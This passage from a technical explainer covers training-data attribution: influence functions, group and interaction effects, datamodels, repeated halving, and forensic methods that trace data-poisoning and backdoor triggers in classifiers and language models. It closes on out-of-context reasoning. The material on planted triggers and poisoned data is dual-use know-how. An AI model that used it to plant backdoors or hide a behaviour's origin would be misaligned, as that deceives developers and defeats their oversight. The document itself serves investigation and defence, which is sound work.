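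One signal appeared with all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone with two targets. When the target came from places where the model had actually written the word, the cosines were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. When the word was simply placed at the start of a reply, they were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. The target's context therefore matters, and averaging over a long response can hide the signal from the few tokens that carry a behaviour. But the same word is on both sides of this comparison, so it doesn't show that token scores can distinguish the responses that caused the behaviour from others that contain the word.

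*Which Rollout Taught It That?* is a preprint by one independent researcher and tests one small model, one algorithm and one artificial word. A text search combined with the advantages would find nearly all of the responsible responses, so the experiment can't show how useful gradients are for tracing a behaviour without distinctive words. The problem with gradient size also depends on how GRPO scales rewards, and may differ in PPO. The results give more reason to check attribution scores before trusting them than to abandon attribution in reinforcement learning.

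### Checks to run on a score

Most of Nautiyal's checks require little extra computation, and the code is public.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Rank by gradient size alone | The targeted score does no better |
| Rank by the model's average log-probability | Fluency predicts the behaviour equally well |
| Calculate the chance level and the best possible result | They are too close for any method to succeed |
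| Confirm that the stored gradients cover the relevant parameters | The behaviour's tokens leave no trace in them |
| Build the target from the model's own responses | The score depends on an invented context |
| Repeat with new responses and new seeds | A different method wins |

The fourth check exists because an early version of BehaviorTrace mistakenly stored only the first 65,536 parameters. These covered about 43 vocabulary entries, which did not include "QZXBT". Investigators also need the original responses, with their rewards, advantages and training steps, which are available only if the developer saved them.

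A score that passes these checks still needs a removal test in which the model writes new responses after the first removal. The random control should come from responses with nonzero advantages. The three final rates in Nautiyal's main experiment have a standard deviation of 30 points, so by the earlier formula, detecting a 30-point fall would take about 16 runs per arm.

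## Why single-example scores miss examples that act together

A removal test takes out a whole group of suspected examples, but most attribution methods choose that group by scoring each example separately. This worked in the OLMo 2 case because the faulty preference pairs all pushed the model in the same direction. It can fail when a group is jointly responsible for a behaviour, meaning either that removing the group changes the behaviour although removing any one example does not, or that the group's effect differs from the sum of the individual effects.

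### Three toy cases

Suppose a training set contains 100 similar examples that together produce a behaviour. Let $f$ be 1 if the trained model shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, ignoring chance variation between training runs. The examples could be redundant, so that any one of them is enough. They could be complementary, so that the model needs all 100. Or there could be a threshold, so that any 20 of them are enough, but fewer are not.

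| | Redundant | Complementary | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples the model needs | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the leave-one-out effects | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Effect of removing all 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest removal that ends the behaviour | 100 | 1 | 81 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the threshold case, the model needs at least 20 of the 100 responsible examples to show the behaviour. A search could find 75 of them with no false positives, and the behaviour would remain after their removal because 25 would be left. The investigator would see the same result after removing 75 irrelevant examples. The behaviour would end only when 81 of the responsible examples were removed.

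Whether an example is redundant therefore depends on the rest of the training data. With 100 of these examples present, removing any one has no measurable effect. If the developers had collected only 20, each would be necessary and have a leave-one-out effect of 1.

### Shapley values

Some attribution methods divide the credit by Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine adding the $n$ examples to the training set one at a time in random order. An example's Shapley value is the average change in $f$ when it joins. If $S$ stands for a set of $k$ other examples, and $f(S)$ for the target after training with those examples, this is

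$$\phi(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=k}\big[f(S \cup \{z\}) - f(S)\big].$$

In the redundant case, an example changes $f$ only if it arrives first, so only the $k = 0$ term is nonzero. It must arrive last ($k = 99$) in the complementary case and twentieth ($k = 19$) in the threshold case. Each example has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving in the required position, so its Shapley value is 0.01 in all three cases.

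Shapley values give redundant examples some credit, and they always add up to the effect of the whole group. But here they are little help in deciding what to remove. Removing 75 threshold examples with a total value of 0.75 changes nothing, while removing one complementary example with a value of 0.01 ends the behaviour. The separate terms for each $k$ distinguish the cases, but averaging them discards that information. Computing the terms also takes a lot of compute, since it requires training runs on subsets of every size.

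### Why influence scores add up

If every example in a group $S$ gets the same small extra weight, the derivation of the influence function is unchanged except that the group's gradients add up:

$$I_f(S) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla L(z) = \sum_{z \in S} I_f(z).$$

This additivity follows from two straight-line approximations, one for how the parameters respond to the weights and one for how $f$ responds to the parameters. Under such approximations, the effect of two changes is the sum of their separate effects, so the formula cannot capture interactions between examples. Additivity is also convenient because, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out, an investigator can compute the scores once per query and take the top $M$ examples for any group size $M$.

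More accurate single-example scores would not solve the problem. In linear regression, one can calculate every leave-one-out effect exactly without retraining, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the examples with the largest exact effects can still fail to form the most influential group. One reason is amplification, where removing similar examples together has a far larger effect than the sum of removing each alone. The other is cancellation, where removing either of two examples alone raises $f$, but removing both raises it less than removing just one.

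Statisticians have long known of a related problem called masking, in which one outlier hides the effect of another. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) found in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that additive scores can miss a small decisive group even in a regression with a single input variable. But additive scores do sometimes find such groups. Broderick and others, whose earlier work Huang and colleagues cite, used them on published economic studies and found that removing 15 of the more than 16,500 households in a microcredit trial reversed its conclusion.

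### Twenty copies of one example

Additive scores can either overestimate or underestimate the effect of near-duplicates, as a small calculation shows. The Bayesian paper warns of overcounting, while Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the scores usually underestimate the effect of removing similar examples.

The earlier model adds $b$ to its prediction when the input has feature B. Suppose 21 of 10,000 training examples have that feature and no other. Twenty are identical copies with a target of 1, and one has a target of 0. Training sets $b$ to the average of the 21 targets, 20/21 or about 0.952, and the target function is $f = b$. For each copy, the influence function estimates an effect on $f$ of 1/441, or about 0.0023.

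| Change to the training data | Actual change in $b$ | Sum of influence estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 1 copy | −0.0024 | −0.0023 |
| Remove 10 copies | −0.043 | −0.023 |
| Remove all 20 copies | −0.952 | −0.045 |
| Add 20 more copies | +0.023 | +0.045 |

The sum is about 1/21 of the actual effect of removing all the copies and about twice the effect of adding the same number. With $m$ copies, $b = m/(m+1)$, a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. The influence function extends the slope at $m = 20$ as a straight line in both directions, but the curve rises more slowly than this line as copies are added and falls faster as they are removed.

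Measuring the single effects before any copies are present makes the overcounting worse. The first copy raises $b$ from 0 to 0.5, so multiplying by 20 would predict a rise of 10. With complementary examples the errors reverse, so the sum of single effects overestimates the effect of removing the group from the full data and underestimates the effect of adding it to data that contains none of its examples.

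Hu and colleagues give a formula for the ratio between removing $c$ copies and removing one in linear regression:

$$\frac{\Delta(c \text{ copies})}{\Delta(1 \text{ copy})} = \frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

Here $h$ is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for an example depends on that example's own target. In this case $h$ is 1/21, so removing all 20 copies has 400 times the effect of removing one. The ratio grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1, which happens when the copies alone determine the prediction. The underestimate is therefore likely to be worst for rare behaviours, as with single examples.

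### Group effects in logistic regression

Koh and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for logistic regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of features. They used five datasets with between 1,800 and 55,000 examples, for tasks such as predicting hospital readmissions, filtering spam and recognising handwritten digits. For most datasets they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They designed many of these groups to make the estimates fail, by putting together examples with similar features or gradients, or examples that all had a large influence on the same test case.

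The estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but were often far from the actual effects. They were usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on a test example. The hundredfold range of group sizes may have made the ranking easier, because larger groups tend to have larger effects.

The estimates also worked for naturally occurring groups. On a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, Koh and colleagues estimated the effect of removing everything a particular crowdworker had written. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the results of retraining, depending on the kind of text. The number of examples a worker contributed did not predict that worker's influence. An investigator could use the same approach to compare data sources, such as the 20 models that wrote the responses in OLMo 2's preference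 data.

Most of the error came from using the curvature of the full dataset. When Koh and colleagues recalculated the Hessian without the group and took a single step towards the new minimum, the estimate was close to the retrained result on most of the datasets they checked. In the model with 20 copies, this step gives exactly −0.952. This method needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, so an investigator can use it to check a few suspected groups but not to search through millions.

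Koh and colleagues also proved that influence estimates do not always produce a good ranking. They constructed a dataset of 120 points and selected pairs for which the influence estimate was unrelated to the more accurate one and sometimes had the opposite sign. In another constructed dataset, every group consisted of copies of a single point, and a low estimate did not imply a small effect. The estimate was least accurate when few of the remaining examples resembled the removed ones. Koh and colleagues did not determine why the estimates were so much better on real data, or whether the same would be true for neural networks.

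### A correction for the parameters

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a term for the curved response of the parameters. Let $p$ be the group's share of the training set and $H_S$ the average Hessian of its members' losses. Let $s_1$ be the first-order estimate of how the parameters move when the group's weight doubles and the weight of everything else falls to compensate. The second-order term is

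$$s_2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(I - H^{-1}H_S\right)s_1.$$

Doubling the group's weight then moves the parameters by about $s_1 + s_2$, and removing the group moves them by about $-s_1 + s_2$. The product $H^{-1}H_S$ compares the group's curvature with that of the whole dataset. If the group has much more curvature than average in the direction it pushes the parameters, $s_2$ points against $s_1$. Including $s_2$ then makes the estimated effect of doubling smaller and that of removal larger, as expected when the group's examples are redundant.

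When 10 of the 20 copies are removed, the correction changes the estimate from −0.023 to −0.033, which is closer to the true −0.043. When all 20 are removed, the correction changes the estimate only from −0.045 to −0.089, which is still less than a tenth of the true effect.

Basu and colleagues tested the correction on logistic regression with synthetic data and handwritten digits, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the examples. It helped little with small random groups, but more with large random groups and groups from a single class, whose removal changes the parameters a lot. When they removed more than 36% of the digits at random, the correction almost always improved the correlation with retraining by more than 40%. For groups of digits from the same class, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every group size.

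Basu and colleagues trained a small neural network with two hidden layers on the same digits. Both the ordinary and the corrected estimates were too low, and neither correlated significantly with the effects measured by retraining, although the correction helped slightly.

### A correction for the target function

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* keeps the straight-line estimate for the parameters and corrects the target function instead. Let $u_z = H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, which divided by $N$ is the estimated change in the parameters when $z$ is removed. Let $H_f$ be the Hessian of the target function. The estimated effect of a group is then

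$$\Delta(S) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z \in S} I_f(z) - \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{z, z' \in S} \kappa(z, z'), \qquad \kappa(z, z') = u_z^\top H_f\, u_{z'}.$$

The first sum is the ordinary estimate. The second has a term for every pair of examples, including each example paired with itself. If $f$ is a test loss that curves upwards, $\kappa$ is positive when two examples move the parameters in similar directions and negative when the directions are opposite.

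In logistic regression with two classes, the pairwise term has a simple form. Let $x$ be an example's features, $y$ its label (0 or 1) and $\sigma$ the model's predicted probability of label 1. Then

$$\kappa(z, z') = (\sigma - y)(\sigma' - y')\, x^\top H^{-1}H_f H^{-1} x'.$$

The first two factors are the model's errors on the two examples, which have the same sign if the labels agree and opposite signs if they differ. Two similar examples are therefore redundant if they share a label, because the model learns little from the second that it did not learn from the first. They are complementary if their labels differ, because together they show where the boundary between the classes lies. The researchers found the same pattern in image classifiers, where average $\kappa$ was lowest for pairs of different classes that looked alike and highest for pairs within one class.

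They tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model:

| Data | Model |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Logistic regression |
| Handwritten digits | Small neural network |
| Pictures of clothing | Small neural network |
| Strength of concrete | Small neural network |
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | Small neural network |
| Colour photographs | ResNet-9, an image-recognition network |

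For each combination, they built 50 groups of 400 examples, or 100 for the small concrete dataset. Each group contained a random example and the examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. They then retrained the model without each group and measured the average loss on test data. Ordinary influence scores ranked the groups well in some cases, but in the harder ones their rank correlation with the retraining results was close to zero. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest correlation in all six combinations, improving it by up to 0.67. Because the groups in each combination were all the same size, differences in group size could not have raised the methods' accuracy, as they might have in Koh and colleagues' tests.

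Basu and colleagues' correction made the estimates unstable in the same tests, and combining the two corrections either changed the results little or made them much worse. The paper's explanation is that a neural network's parameters may not change smoothly as examples gain or lose weight, while a test loss changes smoothly with the parameters.

The pairwise term depends heavily on the choice of target. If $f$ is linear in the parameters, $H_f$ is zero and so is the pairwise term. In the model with 20 copies and $f = b$, the estimate for removing all the copies therefore stays at −0.045. The copies do interact, but through the curvature of the training loss, which this method does not correct for.

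A similar difficulty could arise with language models. Suppose the target is the log-probability of a one-token compliant answer minus that of a one-token refusal. This equals the difference between the two tokens' raw scores, which the model computes before converting them to probabilities. If the raw scores were linear in the parameters, the pairwise term would be zero. A real model's scores are not linear, so some interaction would remain, but the method's success with average test loss may not carry over to this target.

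The paper's language-model experiment tested adding examples rather than removing them. For each of seven tasks, the researchers selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The average score was 57.3 when they chose the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores, 66.9 when they also penalised overlap between examples, and 63.0 when they chose at random. Choosing examples by their individual scores can therefore work worse than choosing at random, probably because the top-ranked examples repeat one another. This is good evidence that interactions between examples matter when choosing data for a large model, but it does not show that pairwise terms can find the group of examples behind an existing behaviour.

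### Groups that pairwise terms cannot describe

Pairwise corrections can give the exact effect of removing two examples but still be badly wrong for a hundred. In the complementary toy case, each example has a leave-one-out effect of 1, and removing any two also has an effect of 1. The correction for each pair is therefore −1, which gives the right answer for two examples, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. All 100 examples form 4,950 pairs, so the estimate for removing them all is 100 − 4,950 = −4,850, when the true effect is 1. Cancelling the error would require corrections for triples, quadruples and larger groups.

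The 20 copies show the same difficulty in a less artificial form. Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression, each higher order of approximation adds a term to a series that converges to the true effect. When all 20 copies are removed, each term is 20/21 times the one before it. One term gives 5% of the true effect, two give 9%, and reaching 90% takes 48. When only 10 copies are removed, each term is less than half the previous one, and two terms already give 77%. A second-order correction is therefore most useful when much of the data that supports the behaviour remains.

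Thresholds are harder still, though this is an argument from the toy case, not an experimental result. When 100 examples are present and the model needs 20, removing up to 80 of them does not change $f$. All single effects are therefore zero, and so are all interactions among up to 80 examples. An investigator who measured all of these perfectly could not tell the responsible examples from 100 irrelevant ones, so adding these interaction terms to a local approximation around the full dataset does not help.

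A smoother target function may identify the responsible examples even when removing any one of them leaves the behaviour unchanged. Suppose each example raises the log-odds of the behaviour by 0.1, so that with $m$ examples they are $0.1(m - 19.5)$. If the model always chooses the more likely of two answers, it shows the behaviour whenever $m$ is at least 20, as in the threshold case. With 100 examples, removing one lowers the log-odds from 8.05 to 7.95, so a target based on log-odds gives every responsible example the same positive score. Dividing 8.05 by 0.1 gives 80.5, which predicts that 81 examples must be removed to stop the behaviour.

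Removing the 75 of the 100 examples that the search found lowers the log-odds to 0.55. The most likely answer stays the same, but if the model samples its answers, the rate of the behaviour falls from 99.97% to 63%. A yes-or-no test that shows no change is therefore only weak evidence that the suspected examples aren't responsible, until the investigator has also checked a continuous measure such as the log-odds.

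This helps only if the underlying quantity is still changing at the full dataset size. If the model switches to a new internal solution after 20 examples and learns nothing more from the other 80, the log-odds will also be flat. If the quantity changes but levels off, as $b$ does, the scores identify the right examples but give the wrong number to remove. Extending the slope at 20 copies would suggest that 420 copies must be removed before $b$ reaches zero.

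Only experiments can show how often language models have thresholds this sharp. Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 apparently has no such threshold, since removing even the smallest sets of suspected training examples reduced it.

When the behaviour has a sharp threshold that no smooth target registers, the evidence has to come from training runs that leave out enough of the responsible examples to fall below it. Random halves of the data would almost never do this, just as they almost never leave out all of 20 near-copies. A random fifth keeps fewer than 20 of the responsible examples about 46% of the time, and the behaviour would then disappear. But these runs also leave out four-fifths of the other data, which could itself end the behaviour.

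## Searching for a responsible group

Retraining can show what a group of examples contributed, but there are far too many possible groups to test. The 378,341 preference pairs in the OLMo 2 case form about 72 billion groups of two, and counting groups of every size, the total has more than 113,000 digits. An investigator therefore has to divide the data into groups first and search among those.

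### Groups that the records define

Many datasets list each example's source, date, topic, annotator or generating model. The investigator can group examples by one of these and retrain without one group at a time. With 20 sources, as in the OLMo 2 case, this takes 20 comparisons. The result is also easy to act on, because a developer can drop a source or check an annotator's other work.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, search for the responsible training data by its source. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model while each keeps its own data. A poisoning attack plants training data that makes the model make an error the attacker chose. Their method, FLForensics, traces the attack to the clients behind it. They developed it because defences applied during training often worked poorly when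 many clients were malicious or the data differed a lot between clients.

Removing one source at a time fails when every source contains enough of the responsible data to produce the behaviour by itself. Suppose 100 examples are responsible, any 20 of them are enough, and five sources supplied 20 each. Removing any one source leaves 80 responsible examples, so the behaviour persists and no source appears responsible. If all 100 examples concern the same topic, removing the data on that topic ends the behaviour. It is therefore worth dividing the data in more than one way before concluding that no group is responsible.

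### Groups of similar examples

When the records are missing or unhelpful, the investigator can group examples by the similarity of their gradients, activations or sparse autoencoder features. A common algorithm, K-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps.

Clustering by gradients groups examples that push the parameters in the same direction, as redundant examples should. But examples in the same answer format also have similar gradients, so a cluster may reflect format more than behaviour. Sparse autoencoder features make the groups easier to interpret, because a person can see what each feature responds to. Kowal and colleagues formed their topic groups this way and summed the influence scores within each group.

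Similarity is a poor guide to finding examples that produce a behaviour only in combination. Two such documents may have different subjects and different gradients, and clustering would then separate them.

### Halving the data repeatedly

If a single example is responsible, repeated halving finds it quickly. The investigator splits the candidates into two halves at random and retrains without one of them. If the behaviour disappears, the responsible example is in the removed half. Otherwise it is in the other half. The next round keeps the half without it in the training data and splits the remaining candidates. A million candidates become 500,000 after one round, about 977 after ten and a single example after 20, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million.

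Variation between training runs makes the search less reliable, because one wrong decision permanently discards the half that contains the responsible group. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 10% of responses when the model is trained on that group and 2% when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. If the investigator trains one model per round and uses 6% as the cut-off, each decision is right 97.7% of the time, but all 20 are right only 63% of the time. Averaging two runs per round raises the chance that all 20 are right to about 95%, but takes 40 runs in total.

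Redundancy causes a more serious failure. Suppose two copies of an example each suffice for the behaviour, and the first split separates them. Removing one half leaves the copy in the other, so the behaviour persists and the investigator wrongly clears the removed half. The cleared copy then returns to the training data and sustains the behaviour in every later round, so after 20 rounds the search ends at an essentially arbitrary example. With 20 copies, a random split has only a 1 in 524,288 chance of putting them all in the same half.

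The investigator can detect this problem by testing both halves in the first round, because the behaviour persists when either half is removed. In each round, they can then continue with a half that still produces the behaviour and leave the other out permanently. This finds one of the 20 copies after 20 rounds, and finding all of them takes about 400 rounds. In the later rounds, the investigator needs to replace the removed data with harmless data, or the model would train on almost nothing.

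This version still fails when the model needs a minimum number of the responsible examples to learn the behaviour. If 100 examples are responsible and the model needs 20, two halvings leave about 25 of them among 250,000 candidates. The next split puts about 12 in each half, so neither half produces the behaviour and the search stops.

### Pruning innocent clusters

Random halves scatter similar examples, but halves based on similarity can keep them together. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, used this idea to trace poisoning attacks on image and malware classifiers. An investigator starts with one input that the model misclassified, the model itself and all its training data. The method then repeats four steps:

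1. For each remaining suspect, compute how the parameters of the model's last layer would change if the model unlearned that example. This is the gradient of a loss that compares the model's output with equal probabilities for every class.
2. Split the suspects into two clusters with K-means.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model to give equal probabilities on that cluster while keeping its answers on the other training data.
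4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, clear the cluster and remove it from the suspects.

The search ends when it can't split or clear anything more, and the remaining examples are the suspected poison. The third step uses fine-tuning instead of a full retraining run. The table shows the loss on the wrong answer for two attacks on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. A low loss means the model is confident in the wrong answer.

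| | BadNet (visible trigger, false labels) | Bullseye Polytope (subtle changes, correct labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| After unlearning an innocent cluster | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| After unlearning a poisoned cluster | 6.91 | 8.81 |
| Average number of rounds | 3.2 | 10.7 |

Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. Between 98.4% and 99.8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found between 96.8% and 99.9% of all the poisoned examples. On the BadNet attack, influence functions stayed below 69% on both measures.

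The examples the method missed may not have mattered much. In an attack that used eyeglasses as the trigger, removing the missed examples lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of random poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%.

In an experiment relevant to redundancy, Shan and colleagues planted two triggers for the same wrong label and put both in the test input. Their method still found the poison with over 98.4% precision and recall, because examples that push the model towards the same label have similar gradients in the last layer.

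This success depends on how the examples are clustered. Under idealised assumptions about training, Shan and colleagues prove that when unlearning a cluster does not weaken the attack, the cluster's share of poison is no higher than average, though it may still contain some. The method can therefore clear a cluster that contains poison if redundant examples in the other cluster are enough to sustain the attack. If it clears neither cluster in the first round, it concludes that no poisoning took place. This rule gave no false alarms on ordinary mistakes or on inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model, but it would also miss a behaviour that depends on complementary examples in both clusters, because unlearning either cluster would disrupt it.

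The problem is harder for language models. Each attack in these tests used planted examples to push the model towards one wrong label. Examples that produce flattery or harmful compliance share no single label, so gradients from the last layer may not separate them from the rest. An investigator could still cluster and prune repeatedly, but use activations or gradients from other layers and measure the behaviour with a log-probability target over many prompts.

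### Datamodels

Clustering requires a guess about which examples belong together. Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced, replace that guess with training runs. The investigator trains $m$ models on random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, each containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and measures the target function for each. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if subset $S_j$ contains example $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A regression then predicts the target from which examples were present:

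$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(f(\theta(S_j)) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The weight $w_i$ estimates how much example $i$ raises the target. The last term, a lasso penalty, sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that most examples don't affect a given behaviour. A datamodel fitted to 300,000 training runs without the penalty predicted new runs worse than one fitted to 10,000 runs with the best penalty.

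Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on a set of satellite photographs. They tried to predict the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one, a smooth quantity much like the difference between compliance and refusal. The datamodels predicted the average result of training on new random subsets with a correlation above 0.99. They also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from CIFAR-10, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Ilyas and colleagues say they have little justification for why such a simple formula works, and they leave the question open.

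They also used the weights to search for a responsible group, the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the model misclassify a given test image. They removed the 10, 20, 40 or more images with the highest weights, retrained each time, estimated how many removals would flip the prediction, and added 20% to that number as a margin. For about half of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training data) was enough. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best alternative method required removing over 600. Retraining confirmed that the chosen group was large enough for more than 90% of the test images.

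### The cost of the regression

With enough runs, the regression recovers the best linear weights, but *DsDm* (2024) notes that collecting the runs takes a lot of computation. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the data and 1.5 million on random tenths. Each model trained on half the data took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so 300,000 of them took about 1,400 processor-hours. If each run took 12 hours, half as long as Jiao and colleagues' largest fine-tuning run, 300,000 runs would take 3.6 million processor-hours, or about $7 million at $2 an hour. But the same runs can be used for every behaviour, so tracing a second one requires only new measurements and another regression.

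Including or excluding whole groups makes the method practical. Suppose there are 20 sources and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. With 210 runs, an investigator could train ten models without each source and ten on everything, giving each source's effect a standard error of 0.9 points. If each run instead includes a random half of the sources, every run provides information about all 20, and the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. This design assumes that the sources' effects roughly add up. It also measures each source's average effect when about half of the others are missing, which may differ from the effect of removing that source from the full dataset.

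### Why small subsets expose redundancy

That difference is useful when examples are redundant. In a poisoning experiment on CIFAR-10, *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) found that randomly removing up to half of the training data did not change the result, so each example's leave-one-out effect must have been close to zero. An example's contribution could be detected only in smaller subsets, where few of its substitutes remained. Since nobody knows in advance which size will work, the paper averages the effect of adding an example over subsets of many sizes.

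If any one of 20 copies is enough to produce a behaviour, adding a copy makes a difference only when the other 19 are absent. When each example is included independently with probability $\alpha$, this happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^{19}$, which falls quickly as the subsets get larger. With enough runs and no penalty, the regression gives each copy this weight. The table compares these copies with the threshold case and with five complementary examples that the model needs together.

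| Share of data kept | One of 20 redundant copies | One of 100 examples, any 20 needed | One of 5 examples, all needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.000002 | Practically 0 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.014 | 0.099 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.135 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 5% | 0.377 | Practically 0 | 0.000006 |

If each run trains on a random 10% of the data, about 1,000 runs would put each redundant copy's weight roughly four standard errors above zero. Those runs take about as much computation as 100 runs on the full data. No feasible number of runs on random halves would find the copies. But a behaviour that appears only after long training might not appear in any model trained on so little data, and the regression would then have no variation to fit.

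The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. For one test image, datamodels fitted to random tenths of the data identified a set of near-duplicates that datamodels fitted to random halves missed. For other images, the larger subsets worked better. When only a few training images support a prediction, small subsets usually lack them, and the regression spreads the effect over many unrelated images. Ilyas and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulated regression problem, where small subsets were better for measuring the effects of large groups and large subsets were better for small groups.

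### Adding interaction terms

A linear datamodel can show that two groups matter without showing how they combine. Suppose groups A and B are each present in a random half of the runs. If either group is enough to produce the behaviour, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the model needs both, each also gets a weight of 0.5. An interaction term separates the two cases:

$$f \approx w_0 + w_A x_A + w_B x_B + w_{AB}\, x_A x_B.$$

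For redundant groups, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are 1 and $w_{AB}$ is −1. For complementary groups, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are 0 and $w_{AB}$ is 1.

Ilyas and colleagues fitted only linear datamodels, which is reasonable given how many interaction terms there would be. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, and each pair would need its own weight. Twenty sources form only 190 pairs, so interaction terms are more practical there. However, measuring an interaction as precisely as a single source's effect takes about four times as many runs, and pairwise terms still don't capture threshold effects.

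Before adding terms, the investigator can check how much the linear version misses. Any function of which examples are present is a sum of terms for single examples, pairs, triples and so on, and a linear datamodel captures only the terms for single examples. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses this decomposition to estimate the best linear datamodel's error without fitting one. In the example of groups A and B, that error is a third of the variation between runs, which would be a clear sign that the groups interact.

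Fitting linear datamodels at two subset sizes can also distinguish redundant groups from complementary ones. If each run includes a group with probability $\alpha$, a redundant group has weight $1-\alpha$ and a complementary group has weight $\alpha$. Reducing $\alpha$ from 50% to 10% therefore raises a redundant group's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers a complementary group's weight from 0.5 to 0.1.

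### What a responsible group proves

Even if a group is sufficient, others may be too. When any 20 of 100 examples are enough, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ sufficient groups of 20, and about $10^{20}$ groups of 81 whose removal ends the behaviour. A search returns one of these groups, and a different random split might return another. An investigator who reports the first group as "the cause" could clear a data supplier whose examples could have produced the behaviour equally well.

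Removal has a similar limitation. If removing a group ends the behaviour, the group contained something necessary, but many of its examples may be irrelevant. Removing a source of 10,000 examples gives the same result whether all of them mattered or only 100 did. The investigator can narrow the group by putting parts of it back and checking whether the behaviour returns. But if the examples are redundant, any part with even one copy brings the behaviour back, so several parts may each look fully responsible.

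The boundary of the group also depends on how the investigator divided the data. Dividing by source produces a responsible source, and dividing by topic produces a responsible topic, even if the same few hundred examples explain both results. Removing only the examples that belong to both the suspected source and the suspected topic can settle this. If their removal has the full effect, the rest of each group was probably irrelevant. If it has little effect, the responsible examples may extend across both groups, or the rest of the data may contain substitutes.

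A division can also leave out some of the responsible data. For example, the fan fiction was in OLMo 3's SFT data, so no division of the model's preference data could have included it.

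## Tracing a conclusion drawn from facts scattered across documents

Investigators searching for the group of training examples responsible for a behaviour usually look for something the examples share with it. In OLMo 2, for example, the faulty preference pairs and the behaviour had compliance in common. Inductive out-of-context reasoning leaves no such clue. The model infers a fact or rule during training that many examples jointly imply but none states, then uses it later without those examples in the prompt. The rule may concern when to behave differently, with no example showing both the condition and the behaviour.

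### A city that no example names

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea and its best-known demonstration in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about five cities identified only by codes, such as "City 50337". One question was how far City 50337 is from Santiago (11,800 kilometres), and others were about compass directions. The codes stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but the training data never linked a code to a name.

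Treutlein and colleagues compared each coded place with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They added random noise of up to 200 km to every distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. With five phrasings of each question and some comparisons between the coded places, they had 5,045 examples for each coded place, about half of them distances. They trained ten models, each with new codes and phrasings, for one pass through the data.

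The models then answered types of questions that were not in the training data. When asked which city a code stood for, they gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When asked to pick a common food of the coded city from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they assigned the right dish a probability of 57%.

A model might say "Paris" often because Paris is famous. To rule this out, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the models gave each answer when the question was about a different code. For multiple-choice questions, they used the original GPT-3.5 as the baseline. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines. When they instead gave the original model up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, it did no better than the baseline. This suggests that the fine-tuned models inferred the location during training, rather than recalling and combining the distances when asked.

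The method failed for less famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Every example also began with an instruction explaining that the codes stood for real cities, so the models only had to infer which city each code stood for.

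### Coins and functions

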